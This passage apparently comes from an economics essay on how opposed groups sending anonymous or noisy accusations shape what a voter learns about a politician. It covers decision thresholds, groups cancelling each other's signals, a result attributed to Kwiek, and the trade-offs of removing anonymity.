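The groups inform her only to avoid the middle outcome, so they need to reveal less when the range between her thresholds is narrower. If the thresholds are 0.5 − d and 0.5 + d, with d below 0.25, each group lies in a share 1 − 2d of the cases where the truth would hurt it. With thresholds of 0.49 and 0.51, this share is 98%, and she would guess correctly 51% of the time. When the thresholds meet, the conflict becomes zero-sum and she learns nothing. Opposed senders reveal everything when their signals are not garbled, because neither can weaken the other's evidence.

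Near-zero-sum conflict doesn't always remove all the information. If the prior is still 0.5 but the thresholds are 0.69 and 0.70, the supporters flood the debate with accusations while the opponents tell the truth. The voter's posterior is 2/3 after an accusation and 0 after a message that he is honest. She learns something, but still re-elects him every time.

In these examples, an accusation can never count as evidence of honesty. Without this restriction, a group that sends at least half of the messages could completely cancel out the other group's information. If the opponents accused only corrupt politicians, for example, the supporters could accuse only honest ones. The voter would then hear accusations against half of the corrupt politicians and half of the honest ones, and learn nothing. The opponents could then reverse the meaning of their messages, and the supporters could reverse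 theirs in response. Kwiek shows that when one group always wants the voter to know more and the other always wants her to know less, this cycle leaves no equilibrium in which each group keeps to a single policy.

He recommends removing anonymity where possible, so that the receiver can decide which sources to trust. That would do harm where anonymity protects honest reporters, as it did in the harassment survey. But the noise in that survey had a known, fixed rate, whereas in a public debate the groups that want to hide the truth choose the noise, and they can add more when somebody else becomes more informative.
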